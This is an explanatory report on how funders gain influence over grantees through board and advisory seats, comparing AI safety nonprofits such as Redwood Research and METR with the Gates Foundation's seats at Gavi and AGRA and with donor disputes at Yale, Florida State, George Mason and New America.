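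Redwood's income did not closely follow the funder's presence on its board. In 2024 it reported contributions of $9,659, although Cotra was a director for eight months of that year. It spent $2.9 million, mostly from money it already had. The low contributions may partly reflect accounting, because nonprofits often record a multiyear grant in the year the funder promises it, but Cotra's seat did not bring in a large new grant in 2024.

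After she left, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.1 million for Redwood's collaborations with outside researchers. Good Ventures describes the grant as part of a public request for proposals in 2025. Redwood could evidently still win funding from Open Philanthropy without an Open Philanthropy employee on its board.

### Boards with and without funders

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI systems with human interests, had a board similar to Redwood's early one. Christiano founded ARC, and Karnofsky was its secretary and treasurer in 2022. According to the copy of ARC's filing for that year on Siviq, the two men were also both directors of Redwood. The disclosure gives Karnofsky's office at ARC but doesn't mention that he also led a major funder. ARC's board reviewed conflict disclosures at its annual meeting, which is sensible but could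 miss a conflict over a grant that came up between meetings.

The boards below differ greatly in size and in their ties to funders. They are not a representative sample of the field.

| Organization | Date | Board members | Ties to funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Late 2021 | 3 | Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy |
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | At least 2 | Karnofsky |
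| Redwood Research | End of 2024 | 3 | Open Philanthropy's last employee had left in August |
| Effective Ventures (UK) | June 2025 | 3 | Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy employee |
| FAR.AI | 2026 | 5 | Two are FAR.AI executives; the list gives no employers for the other three |
| Partnership on AI | 2026 | At least 17 | One from the Ford Foundation, six from large technology companies |

FAR.AI, which does research on AI safety and runs events for the field, has a board more typical of a small nonprofit. Two of its co-founders, Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, serve on it with Sawyer Bernath, Bri Treece and Lawrence Chan.

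The Partnership on AI has a very different board. Technology companies helped found the coalition, which brings together companies, universities and civil society groups to discuss how to develop AI responsibly. Its *Our Team* page lists directors from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, along with Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation.

On a board of 17, one member has about a 20% chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the other 16 is equally likely to vote yes or no. On the same assumption, six members who always voted together would win about 97% of the time, because they would lose only if at least nine of the other 11 opposed them. These six companies compete with one another and will often disagree, so the real figure must be much lower. But on a question that affected them all in the same way, such as how strictly to judge AI developers, they could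 have far more influence together than any one of them has alone. At least anyone can see which companies are represented and discount the organization's recommendations accordingly.

### Jaan Tallinn as donor and director

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, funds AI safety organizations and helps govern some of them. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He has served on the boards of the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given Redwood about $1.3 million by early 2023.

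Tallinn gives his own money, so he does not face the same conflict as Karnofsky or Cotra. He has no employer to mislead if he hears bad news at a board meeting and wants to keep giving.

However, the other directors could find Tallinn's presence harder to ignore than that of a funder's employee, because he can stop giving whenever he likes, while a program officer may change jobs or fail to persuade her colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of recommenders to assess applicants, which partly separates its grants from Tallinn's board seats, but he still chooses where his money goes.

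His importance as a director also depends on how much of an organization's income he provides. If a charity has many large donors, he might matter mainly because he helped found it, but if it relies on his money, even his casual opinions could change its plans.

### Whether newer money brings seats

Employees of AI companies could become important donors to AI safety, but some organizations cannot take their money. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, studies the products of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so it does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has not taken funding from the companies either, though they give it free access to their models, which it uses heavily.

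This policy deals with the problem before anyone has to decide about a board seat. It is stricter than asking a donor to leave the room, with good reason for an evaluator, because a company's employee could have a large financial stake in METR's findings. It also means METR has to find its money elsewhere. METR's named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

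METR's policy leaves some ties with the companies in place. Access to their models is valuable, and a company could in principle reduce it after an unwelcome report. METR has promised that when it cannot remove a conflict, it will disclose the conflict in the affected assessments.

The OpenAI Foundation, another new source of money, appointed Christiano, who had founded ARC and helped to govern Redwood, to its own board in September 2026. It also made him a non-voting observer on the board of the company it controls, and a member of the committee that oversees safety and security at both the foundation and the company.

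If the foundation considered a grant to ARC, it would have to manage a conflict of interest on its own board that ARC's list of directors would not necessarily reveal. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. This recusal is broad because testing models is a large part of the center's work. The foundation did not explain in its announcement what he would do about a grant to an organization he founded.

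### Ties that a list of directors misses

Cotra now works at METR, a connection that its board list would not show. She led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for its AI grants in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. A former grantmaker on staff may have more influence over daily research than a director who attends a few meetings a year. But she no longer works for a funder, and her knowledge of the field is an obvious reason to hire her. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist in 2024, has also joined METR's staff.

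METR began as a project of ARC and used Constellation while it was getting started. In early 2023, three of its employees had come through Redwood's training and recruitment programs. These ties, which did not require a shared director, gave people at Redwood, ARC and METR many chances to exchange ideas and news, often in an office where Open Philanthropy's staff also worked.

An accurate list of directors can still omit what a reader most needs to know about them. METR's *Emma Abele* is helpfully detailed, explaining that Abele, a board member, helped turn METR into an independent nonprofit and has been on leave from it since February 2025. FAR.AI's three outside directors are listed without their employers, so a reader has to look up each one to check for ties to a funder.

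Tax filings are more systematic, but they define independence narrowly. Redwood counted two of its three directors as independent in 2024. The Internal Revenue Service mostly looks at whether directors receive money from the organization, and under its instructions, a donation of any size does not by itself make a director dependent. Unpaid directors who work for the main funder can therefore count as independent, even if they make up the whole board.

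## The Gates Foundation: board seats as a written policy

Redwood's written rule on conflicts covered directors who stood to make money from a decision, but not a director whose employer was Redwood's main funder. The *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* of the Gates Foundation, the largest private philanthropy in global health, covers that situation in detail. It explains when the foundation will place an employee on a grantee's board, what that employee may not do and what can go wrong, and it gives reasons for its rules. The public version dates from May 2010, and the foundation may have changed its rules since then.

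### When the foundation sponsors a seat

A sponsored seat is part of the employee's job. The foundation pays travel costs, provides liability insurance and lets the employee use working time for it. The employee may not accept a fee from the grantee. Before joining, the employee must get written approval from a senior manager, look into the grantee's finances and governance, and take or sign up for training in a director's legal duties. Anyone who has worked for the grantee must wait at least 12 months before taking a seat.

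The policy approves board seats in five situations. The first is when the foundation is creating a new organization and wants to help it get started, as it did with AGRA, which works on African agriculture. The second is when it provides significant funding and wants to see how the grantee spends it, as with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund, which funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The third is when it has given a large sum that the grantee will invest for years, and the fourth is when it has itself invested in a nonprofit. The fifth is when employees join the boards of associations that represent the nonprofit sector. Any other seat needs a review by the foundation's top lawyer and approval from its chief executive.

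Funding counts as significant if the foundation makes a grant of more than $20 million or supplies more than half of an organization's money in any year. By that test, Open Philanthropy could have justified a seat at OpenAI, Effective Ventures or Redwood. Its OpenAI grant was $30 million, and it supplied more than half the income of the other two. But a grant can meet the dollar threshold without making the recipient dependent on the funder. Gavi expected to have about $13.6 billion for 2021 through 2025, so $20 million was less than 1% of its average annual budget, though the same amount could pay for all of a small research group's work.

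The foundation does not intend these seats to be permanent. Each year, senior managers should ask whether the grantee has found other funders and independent board members, and whether the seat is achieving its purpose. Employees must consider alternatives before taking a seat. Most of these alternatives, such as sending an observer, resemble the ones NCFP suggests, but the policy also mentions a separate advisory board for funders.

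### Limits on the foundation's power

The foundation's representatives may never form a majority of a grantee's board, hold a veto over its actions or have supermajority rights (special powers over decisions that need more than a simple majority). The foundation also wants to limit how many seats it sponsors at any one organization, because more seats would mean more legal risk and more staff time. They could also create problems under the US tax rules that affect whether a heavily supported grantee remains a public charity and whether grants count toward the amount a foundation must give away each year.

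These reasons are mostly about protecting the foundation. The limits also benefit grantees, but they still allow the foundation a lot of influence. The foundation could hold two of five board seats and still comply, and two members who always vote together can decide most close votes on a board that small.

The policy is stricter when a program officer would both manage a grant and sit on the grantee's board. Because of "inherent conflicts of interest," this requires the chief executive's approval. The foundation expects to approve it mainly when forming a new organization, so that the program officer can serve on the first board while recruiting other members. Claire Zabel's two roles at Effective Ventures would have needed an unusual exception, because the charity was already well established.

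This safeguard works only if the chief executive is not the one with the conflict. If the same rule had applied to Holden Karnofsky's board seat at Redwood, he would have needed permission from himself or his co-chief executive.

Even an employee who does not manage the grant must stay out of the board's discussions of grants and contracts from the foundation, and may not give final approval to a grant to the organization. The foundation's records should explain how it is managing the conflict.

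Employees can also join nonprofit boards as private volunteers, usually without a manager's approval, but the foundation's general conflict rules still apply. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) summarizes these rules. An employee who sits on another organization's board must disclose the position and must not help decide on or manage a grant to that organization, or help it write a proposal. If recusal is impossible, the employee must document that a manager approved the final decision.

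The rule for advisory boards is much looser. An employee who advises a grantee, and has no legal duties to it in that role, may also manage a grant to it with only their own manager's approval. The rule makes sense as a way to avoid conflicting legal duties, but it does little to limit influence. An adviser who controls the next grant may have more influence than a director who does not, and has no duty to put the grantee first.

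### A conflict that recusal does not reach

The main problem, which the policy acknowledges, is that a director's duties can be "at direct odds with" the foundation's reasons for wanting a seat. An employee on a grantee's board owes the grantee a greater duty than they owe the foundation, even though they are there to represent the foundation, which pays their expenses.

The policy's example is a grantee choosing its annual strategy, when one option may be better for the grantee's long-term health and another may fit the foundation's strategy much more closely. Suppose a research charity could either build a general laboratory that many funders would support or concentrate on one vaccine that the foundation wants. A foundation employee on the charity's board has a legal duty to favor the laboratory if it is better for the charity, but a professional reason to favor the vaccine.

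The required recusal does not solve this, because it covers only discussions of the foundation's grants and contracts. The board could choose the vaccine without discussing a grant or contract. The employee would have to declare the conflict if the grantee's own rules required it, but could still speak and vote. A broader recusal would remove the conflict but leave the employee with little to do on the board.

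The policy also acknowledges that a director's duty of confidentiality can prevent them from sharing bad news with the foundation. This undercuts one of the foundation's reasons for taking a seat, which is to monitor how large grantees spend its money. The policy offers training, legal advice and the alternatives to a seat, but no way for the director to satisfy both organizations.

### One seat at Gavi and the Global Fund, two at AGRA

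| Organization | Date | Voting seats | Foundation employees | Basis for the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | July 2026 | 27 | 1 | Permanent seat for the foundation |
| Global Fund | Late 2026 | 20 | 1 | One seat shared by private foundations |
| AGRA | End of 2024 | 11 | 2 | Individual directors |

Gavi gives permanent board seats to only four institutions: the Gates Foundation, UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank. Gavi says its representative seats give institutions formal input into all its policies. The seats are meant to give these institutions a say over strategy, whereas trustees of an ordinary English charity are not supposed to act for whoever appointed them.

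Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026) lists Greg Widmyer, a senior adviser at the foundation, as a board member and his colleague Sue Graves as his alternate. If each of the other 26 voting members were equally likely to vote yes or no, Widmyer's vote would have about a 15% chance of deciding the result.

The foundation's involvement in Gavi goes beyond its one vote. According to the minutes of Gavi's December 2025 board meeting (Gavi, 2025), Widmyer would serve on the governance committee and the committee for market-sensitive decisions, and another foundation employee would join the audit and finance committee. Four foundation staff attended the meeting in addition to Widmyer and Graves. Because they attend openly, Gavi knows that the foundation is hearing the discussion, which eases the confidentiality problem.

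At the Global Fund, one board member represents all private foundations, which choose that person among themselves. The Global Fund's *Members* lists Kieran Daly of the Gates Foundation in the seat, with an alternate from the Kaiser Family Foundation. Daly also oversees the Gates Foundation's relationship with the Global Fund. That may not amount to managing a grant, and the chief executive may have approved it, but it closely links his work for the foundation with his work on the board. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has a rotating seat for philanthropic funders, which recently passed from the Wellcome foundation to a Gates Foundation employee.

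AGRA's board is smaller, and two foundation employees sat on it at the end of 2024. The directors' report in AGRA (2025) lists Rodger Voorhies and Martien van Nieuwkoop, who joined in July 2024. AGRA's *Rodger Voorhies* describes him as president of the foundation's division for global growth and opportunity and chair of AGRA's audit and risk committee. On a board of 11, two members who always voted together would decide 49% of votes if each of the other nine had a 50% chance of voting yes, or 8% if each had an 80% chance.

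Van Nieuwkoop leads the foundation's work on agricultural development, according to the Gates Foundation's *Martien van Nieuwkoop*, so he probably supervises the people who handle any grants to AGRA. The 2010 policy bars a grant manager from the board but does not mention the manager's boss, who may hold the seat as long as someone else gives final approval. This separation is weak because a grant manager may hesitate to criticize an organization that their boss helps govern.

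Both men were still on AGRA's board in early 2026. Voorhies may no longer have been a foundation employee, since PSU Connect's *Gates Foundation Appoints New Leaders, Strengthens Africa and India Operations* reports that Hari Menon had become president of Voorhies's division. The foundation's presence has lasted far beyond AGRA's start in 2006. AGRA has other large funders, including the Mastercard Foundation, which gave it $350 million, according to Devex's *Alice Ruhweza's vision for AGRA and African agriculture*. Under the policy, other sources of funding are a reason to consider giving up a seat.

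AGRA has also had a link to the foundation's own board through Strive Masiyiwa, who became a trustee of the Gates Foundation in 2022. He chaired AGRA's board in 2018, according to Khusoko's *Former Ethiopian PM Hailemariam Desalegn joins the AGRA Board* (2018). In Radio Free's *New Zimbabwean Board Member Will Not Diversify Gates Foundation's Approach* (2022), a US researcher and a Zimbabwean farmer objected that all the new trustees had close financial ties to the foundation and shared its faith in technology. The appointment could have given AGRA's views more weight at the foundation, or the foundation may have chosen Masiyiwa because he already agreed with it.

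### What money and expertise did at Gavi

The foundation had its largest effect on Gavi before Gavi had a formal board. In early 1999, international organizations and the Rockefeller Foundation were already planning a vaccine alliance. The Gates Foundation then indicated that it might give $750 million and invited the partners to an informal board meeting that July. It wanted measurable results and did not want its money to replace government funding. The alliance's board first met formally in October, and the foundation signed the grant agreement a month later, according to *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book. A funder that can start an organization on this scale has a say in its purpose even if it never takes a board seat.

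For Gavi's first decade, the foundation's seat did not carry a vote on most spending. The alliance's board set the strategy, while a separate US charity governed by independent individuals held the money and made the funding decisions. The two boards merged in 2009. By June 2022 the foundation had committed $4.1 billion to Gavi.

The foundation also influenced Gavi through the terms of its gifts, which did not require a vote on the board. In 2011 the foundation and the British government set aside about $110 million to match private donations, which gave Gavi a strong reason to look for corporate partners. When Unilever put €2.9 million into a campaign promoting handwashing and immunization, Gavi matched it. According to the Cambridge chapter, Gavi would have been unlikely to spend money on such promotion otherwise.

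Expertise also mattered. In 2013 an Indian manufacturer agreed to sell a vaccine against five diseases for $1.19 a dose, compared with an average price of $2.17 the year before. The foundation had paid for technical support to help the company enter the market, and Gavi guaranteed to buy a certain volume. The foundation may have learned what Gavi needed through the board, but it could have paid for the same support without a board seat.

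### Looking for an effect of the seat

A close vote is the most obvious place to look for the influence of the foundation's seat. In December 2005, Gavi's board voted by a narrow margin to support countries' wider health systems as well as vaccines, according to *The Health Systems Funding Platform*. To judge whether the seat affected the result, one would need to know how the foundation's representative voted and whether they persuaded anyone else.

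The decision moved Gavi beyond vaccines, but the new program still came to resemble the foundation's other work. *The GAVI Alliance and the 'Gates approach' to health system strengthening* (Storeng, 2014), an ethnographic study, found that Gavi's support for health systems had become typical of a "Gates approach," which favors targeted technical solutions and measurable results and pays less attention to social and political conditions than broader ideas about health systems do. This is good evidence that Gavi's priorities matched the foundation's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the foundation's board seat caused the match, because the foundation's money and the shared outlook of people who chose to work at Gavi could have had the same effect.

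*Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* gives a more favorable account. It describes Gavi's board as inclusive and without a dominant member, even though most of the early money came from the foundation and five governments. Both accounts could be right, because a funder does not have to dominate board meetings if the organization was built around aims the funder already supports.

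The United States is a useful comparison. At the December 2025 meeting, one member indicated that the US would suspend direct funding unless Gavi changed its portfolio, citing concerns including vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. The chair of Gavi's program committee replied that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety, and the board did not make the change. A month later, the US had no seat, and Gavi said in *Scoop* (Ravelo, 2026) that donor governments allocate their seats according to financial commitments and that the US had not made a pledge.

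So a major funder can have a seat, threaten to withhold money and still fail to get its way. The Gates Foundation differs from a government funder because its seat is permanent, while a government has to keep paying to keep its place. If the foundation cut its donations sharply, it would lose leverage but presumably keep its vote, its committee places and its access to discussions. The seat therefore adds to the influence its money gives it, although this hasn't been tested.

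### Criticism of the foundation's role, and a defense of the seat

Much of the criticism concerns the foundation's money and decisions rather than its board seats. *Corporate practices and health* argues that foundations gain a say in international priorities by financing bodies such as WHO, Gavi and the Global Fund, and that personal interests often drive those priorities. *Epidemiological accountability* quotes the editors of *The Lancet*, who complained that the foundation's first guiding principle was that the "interests and passions of the Gates family" drive its work, and asked whether such a whimsical principle was good enough.

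Stuckler and colleagues studied board links directly, but mostly those between foundations and companies. They found that people moved between five large US foundations and the food and drug industries, and that the foundations held shares in some companies their grants could help. For example, the Gates Foundation owned more than 15 million Coca-Cola shares while giving $7.5 million to a project that helped fruit farmers supply Coca-Cola. Less than 3% of the foundation's global health money went to chronic non-infectious diseases, some of which are linked to sugary drinks.

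Stuckler and colleagues identify possible conflicts, but they acknowledge that they could not tell whether any link had led to a particular decision. Some of the holdings had also changed by the time they wrote, because the foundation had sold large stakes in drug companies in 2009. Their study supports asking for better disclosure, but it does not measure the influence of a seat on a grantee's board.

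The Cambridge chapter defends the foundation's seat on Gavi's board, arguing that a seat can make a large funder more accountable. On the board, the foundation has to state its views in front of governments and other members, who can disagree with it and outvote it. When it gives money directly to WHO, it can affect priorities without going through the process that WHO's member states use to set them. Around the time of the 2011 study, the foundation was giving WHO about $150 million, or 4% of its budget.

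This is a good argument as it applies to the other board members, but the public learns much less. Gavi's minutes for December 2025 mostly attribute remarks to "one Board member" or "several members" and give no vote counts. A reader can find out that Widmyer attended, but not what he argued for or whether anyone changed their mind.

The minutes do name members who recused themselves. Gavi lets organizations that could receive money from a decision discuss it but not vote on it. It was stricter in 2011, when it asked vaccine manufacturers to leave the room before the board discussed funding new vaccines. The manufacturers objected that they had useful things to say about production. At the December 2025 meeting, representatives of UNICEF, WHO, the World Bank, research institutes, civil society groups and manufacturers recused themselves from one or more decisions. Candidates for committee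 seats, including Widmyer, also stayed out of the decision on those appointments. But the minutes record no recusal by him on spending or programs, presumably because the foundation gives Gavi money and does not receive it. Gavi's rule, like the foundation's own, can stop people from voting money to their employer, but it still lets a funder's employee vote for the strategy the funder prefers.

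## Universities and think tanks: donors on advisory and selection bodies

The Gates Foundation lets an employee who manages a grant also advise the grantee, and requires only a manager's approval. This is reasonable if advisers have little power. Universities are a good place to check whether they do, because donors often want assurance about how a program will use their money, while professors insist on choosing teachers and courses themselves. Several disputes have also made the terms of the gifts public.

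### Yale's board of visitors

Yale's Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy teaches statecraft and leadership to about two dozen students a year. Alumni Nicholas Brady, a former US Treasury secretary, and Charles Johnson, a mutual fund billionaire, endowed it with $17.5 million in 2006. In 2013 Johnson gave Yale another $250 million, the largest gift in its history.

The 2006 agreement called for a "board of visitors," five outsiders who would advise on appointing practitioners from politics, the military and the media to teach alongside the professors. Yale never set up the board, and Beverly Gage, a historian who became the program's director in 2017, had not heard of it until Brady sent her the clause.

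Schuessler (2021) reported in the New York Times article *Leader of Prestigious Yale Program Resigns, Citing Donor Pressure* that a week after the 2020 presidential election, Bryan Garsten, a political scientist who taught in the program, published an article calling Donald Trump a demagogue. Brady complained the next day and began asking Gage about her syllabus and practitioners. In a later call, he told her that she was not teaching the subject "the way Henry Kissinger would," and she agreed. He sent her the clause that day.

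Pericles Lewis, a vice provost, checked the agreement and told Gage that Yale had a legal obligation to create the board. Gage insisted that its members vary in generation, politics and expertise, and that the donors not choose them. By her account, Lewis told her in February 2021 that the donors were threatening to sue for what remained of the endowment, and she heard that Johnson's $250 million might be in doubt too. She said Lewis told her in March that Johnson wanted Kissinger and two other prominent Republicans, Stephen Hadley and Thomas Kean, on the board. A week later she learned that Yale's president, Peter Salovey, was going ahead with a board that included all three. She resigned as director but remained a professor.

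Lewis did not recall any threat to sue or any mention of the $250 million. He said that the donors strongly wanted Kissinger but did not pick anyone else, and that the board "wouldn't have a controlling power." Yale created the board, with Kissinger, Hadley and Kean among its five members, as Yale Daily News (2022) later reported.

Even if Lewis is right, donors who had no apparent right to appoint anyone got the member they most wanted. Gage saw part of the agreement and told the Yale Daily News that it explicitly gave Yale's president the power to appoint the board's members. The agreement therefore entitled the donors to a board, but Yale could have chosen other members. The donors' influence over who served probably came from Yale's wish to keep them happy. The university was preparing to launch the public phase of a $7 billion fundraising campaign.

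Gage left as the program's director because of the board, before it had given any advice. Lewis stressed that the board would deal only with practitioners, not the curriculum, but practitioners teach, so choosing them partly determines what students learn. Still, the donors do not seem to have got the course they wanted. Michael Brenes, the interim director, told Yale Daily News that he would continue Gage's approach, including the social movements she had added to the syllabus. Five senior professors formed a group to support him.

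Some at Yale doubted that anyone had violated academic freedom. Steven Smith, a political scientist, said in Yale Daily News' *How academic freedom might be protected, or not* that he wanted proof of specific agreements that restricted it. A professor familiar with the program had told the chair of the faculty senate that nobody meant the 2006 agreement to interfere with the curriculum, according to Yale Daily News (2021). That may well be true, but Brady used the clause 14 years later, so the original intention gave little protection.

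Yale did not announce Gage's resignation, and the dispute became public because she talked to the New York Times six months later. Salovey apologized the next day for the "unsolicited input from donors" she had faced. In 2022, after a faculty committee reviewed Yale's gift policy, he agreed to add a clause to relevant gift agreements giving faculty and staff authority over all decisions about how to use a gift, according to the Yale Daily News article *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols*. The clause would make it easier to refuse a donor like Brady, but a president could still choose advisers to please a donor. Yale had shown more resolve in 1995, when it returned $20 million to the Bass family because the donor wanted too much control over faculty and curriculum, as a letter to the Yale Daily News pointed out.

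### Florida State: an advisory board with a veto

In 2008, Florida State University signed an agreement with the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports research and teaching on free societies and markets. The plan was to spend up to $6.59 million, mostly on faculty positions in economics, with $1.5 million coming from the foundation. In consultation with the chair of the economics department, the foundation chose the three members of an advisory board that could do more than comment.

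According to Inside Higher Ed, which obtained the agreement in 2011, the board had two powers over hiring. It recommended which candidates on the professors' first list should qualify for funding, and it had to approve the professors' finalist before the program's money could pay the salary. In one round, the board cut a list of 50 candidates to 17. Truthdig's *Koch Buys Right to Pick FSU Faculty* quotes a newspaper report that the foundation rejected nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions in 2009.

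Two of the three board members were economists at Florida State, and the third was an outside representative of the foundation. The board's decisions had to be unanimous, so the representative could block any candidate, even one both economists approved. If each economist independently had an 80% chance of approving a candidate, both would approve 64% of the time, and the representative's vote would then decide the outcome. Under majority rule, that vote would decide the outcome only when the economists disagreed, which would happen 32% of the time.

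Eric Barron, the university's president, defended the board by saying that only the faculty could propose a candidate, and that if the board refused to approve one, the university could still hire that person with other money. He compared the board to one that oversees a gift for sacred music and turns down a jazz musician. Ryan Stowers of the foundation added that charitable foundations have a legal duty to spend money on their mission and should care how recipients use it.

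The first argument is weaker than it sounds. According to FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus' *A Student Review of FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015), both sides acknowledged in a document attached to the agreement that Florida State would not otherwise hire for these positions. If there was no other money, refusing to fund a candidate meant refusing to hire them. The comparison with music is better, since a donor may reasonably pay for one subject and not another. But the agreement's stated purpose was to advance the principles of a free society, which is closer to a point of view than to a subject. A board choosing candidates for that purpose could easily screen them by their conclusions.

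The student review comes from campaigners against the foundation's role in universities, but it quotes useful documents. In a 2007 memo, Bruce Benson, then the economics chair, told his department that the prospective donors would pay only if it hired professors who would teach the merits of markets and the failings of government. He also wrote that the foundation would not commit the proposed amount unless he stayed on as chair. The foundation was therefore using money to influence who ran the department before any advisory board existed. The agreement gave it further leverage by letting it withdraw on 15 days' notice to protect its objectives, and by making funding for some teaching posts depend on a satisfactory annual evaluation from the advisory board.

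The foundation probably had more effect on whom the department hired than on what those people did afterward. An early draft of a faculty committee's 2011 review recorded that the economics professors unanimously considered the two new hires outstanding scholars, and that there were no limits on their research or teaching. This is good evidence because the draft was otherwise very critical of the agreement and recommended that the university consider ending it. The milder final review recommended suspending some provisions until the university could revise them. Barron told the Jacksonville Daily Record that the agreement left open the possibility of more influence than anyone had intended.

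Two professors from outside the economics department revealed the arrangement. They knew nobody in economics but decided to read the agreement, according to their article for the AAUP, the main US association of university professors. After reading it, they wrote a column about it in the local newspaper.

The university and the foundation revised the agreement in February 2013, and Academe Blog (2015) printed the new text. Two of the three board members now had to come from the department, but the foundation still chose them and decisions still had to be unanimous. More importantly, Florida State University said the department and the dean could ask the foundation for money only after they had decided to hire someone and committed to paying the salary from university funds if necessary. A faculty senate committee was satisfied that this protected academic freedom.

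If the university keeps to that order, the board can no longer stop an appointment. The department could still favor candidates it expects the foundation to support, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect. But the same is true whenever a department hopes for a grant.

### George Mason: two places out of five

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, had similar agreements with the Koch Foundation but kept them private for much longer. It made them public in 2018, three days after a court hearing over its refusal to release them, according to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*. For years administrators had denied that the foundation's donations inhibited academic freedom.

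Under deals from 2007 and 2009, the foundation chose two of the five members of the committee that assessed candidates for a professorship, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money*. Through advisory boards, the foundation could also influence how the university evaluated the professors' performance. If the committee decided by majority, two nominees who always voted together could settle most close votes. It is unclear whether the foundation's nominees ever changed an appointment.

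The foundation denied that it had a say in hiring or firing. Hardin (2018) wrote in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* that the grants had helped the university hire award-winning teachers, and that the foundation had taken the earlier criticism at Florida State seriously. The Charles Koch Foundation (2018) described the agreements as old and inactive in *An open letter to our current and future university partners*. These are fair points about the foundation's later conduct and the quality of the professors, but they do not address the objection that a donor had chosen two-fifths of a selection committee. Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, conceded that the agreements fell short of the academic independence he expected.

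Cabrera ordered a review that covered hundreds of agreements and found problems in nearly 30, according to the Associated Press' *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch*. The Koch agreements were therefore not the only ones with problems. The reviewers found nothing "egregious," but UnKoch My Campus complained in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that they had left out research centers such as Mercatus, which promotes free-market ideas. The omission was significant because the professorships in the 2007 and 2009 deals were connected to Mercatus.

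George Mason University now refuses gifts that give a donor influence over whether particular people keep their jobs, or that require scholars to reach a particular conclusion. Faculty representatives sit on the committee that advises on whether to accept gifts. The Charles Koch Foundation has also become more open, and has published its *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement* (2018) on its website. It signed the seven-year deal in March of that year, shortly before the old agreements became public.

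### New America: a former chair's displeasure

When Eric Schmidt complained to New America, a Washington think tank with more than 200 employees, he had no committee to work through. He had chaired the think tank until 2016, and its main conference room was called the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab. He was also still executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Washingtonian (2018) put the total funding from Schmidt, his foundation and Google at nearly $20 million, while Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reported more than $21 million from Google alone.

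New America also housed Open Markets, a program that criticized the power of large companies. In June 2017 its leader, Barry Lynn, published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. According to Lynn, Schmidt told New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy about the statement. It disappeared from the think tank's website and came back a few hours later, as Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America* recounts. A couple of days later, Slaughter called Lynn to her office. She told him in an email that it was time for New America and Open Markets to part ways. Nearly 10 employees and unpaid fellows would have to leave.

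Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called it "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied her to expel the program because of the statement. She argued that Google had long known Open Markets' views because the program had worked at New America for more than 10 years, and said she and Lynn had spent the past two months discussing how to make it independent. Schmidt also denied that his displeasure had anything to do with the decision, according to Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*.

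Slaughter's first argument has some force, because Open Markets' survival under Schmidt's chairmanship is hard to explain if he wanted to use his seat to remove it. Her second argument is weak because she was writing on August 30, which puts two months earlier at the end of June, just after Lynn had praised the fine.

Her own emails also count against her. In one quoted by The Intercept (2017), she told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others." She was clearly worried that his work could cost New America money, but this does not prove that Google asked her to do anything. A chief executive who hopes for a larger grant can guess what a donor would like and act on it without being asked. If that happened here, her denial and Lynn's suspicion would both be partly right.

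Schmidt no longer had a seat, so any influence came from informal pressure and the hope of more money. Having been chair may have made it easier for him to complain directly to Slaughter, but a donor of that size could probably have reached her anyway. Outsiders know as much as they do because the New York Times reported the split, after which New America released three of Slaughter's emails and The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's replies.

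### Giving a funder an advisory role safely

A research organization that wants a funder's advice should ask what would happen if it ignored that advice. Suppose an AI safety group invites an employee of its main funder to join a panel that ranks research proposals. The panel is advisory if the group can choose a low-ranked project without risking its next payment. But if the funder looks at the rankings before deciding whether to pay, the panel has something close to a veto, whatever its official powers.

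Limiting the funder's share of the votes is not enough, because a minority can sometimes block a decision. Under Florida State's 2013 gift policy, donors on selection committees should control no more than 49% of the votes, but under the Koch agreement, one vote in three could block a decision. A better rule would limit the power of the funder's representatives to block decisions as well as their power to approve them.

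The organization should also choose the advisers itself, for fixed terms, and cancel unused advisory rights. If the Yale clause had expired after five years, Brady would have had to ask for a new board in 2020, and Yale could have declined. It would also help if funders took complaints to a senior manager instead of the researcher concerned. Gage had to defend her syllabus and a colleague's newspaper article to the donor who had endowed her program.

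Florida State's practice of hiring first and seeking money later is a good safeguard for an organization that can afford the salary, but a small nonprofit that gets most of its income from one funder usually can't. It would do better to keep the funder's employees off panels that choose people or projects, and to ask for their advice on technical questions, where other experts can easily check it. In the longer run it needs more donors. Gage later co-chaired a Yale committee that opposed abolishing tuition, partly because doing so would make the university more dependent on a few large donors. The committee warned that such dependence could lead to undue influence (Adams, Gage and colleagues, 2026, *Report of the Yale Committee on Trust in Higher Education*).

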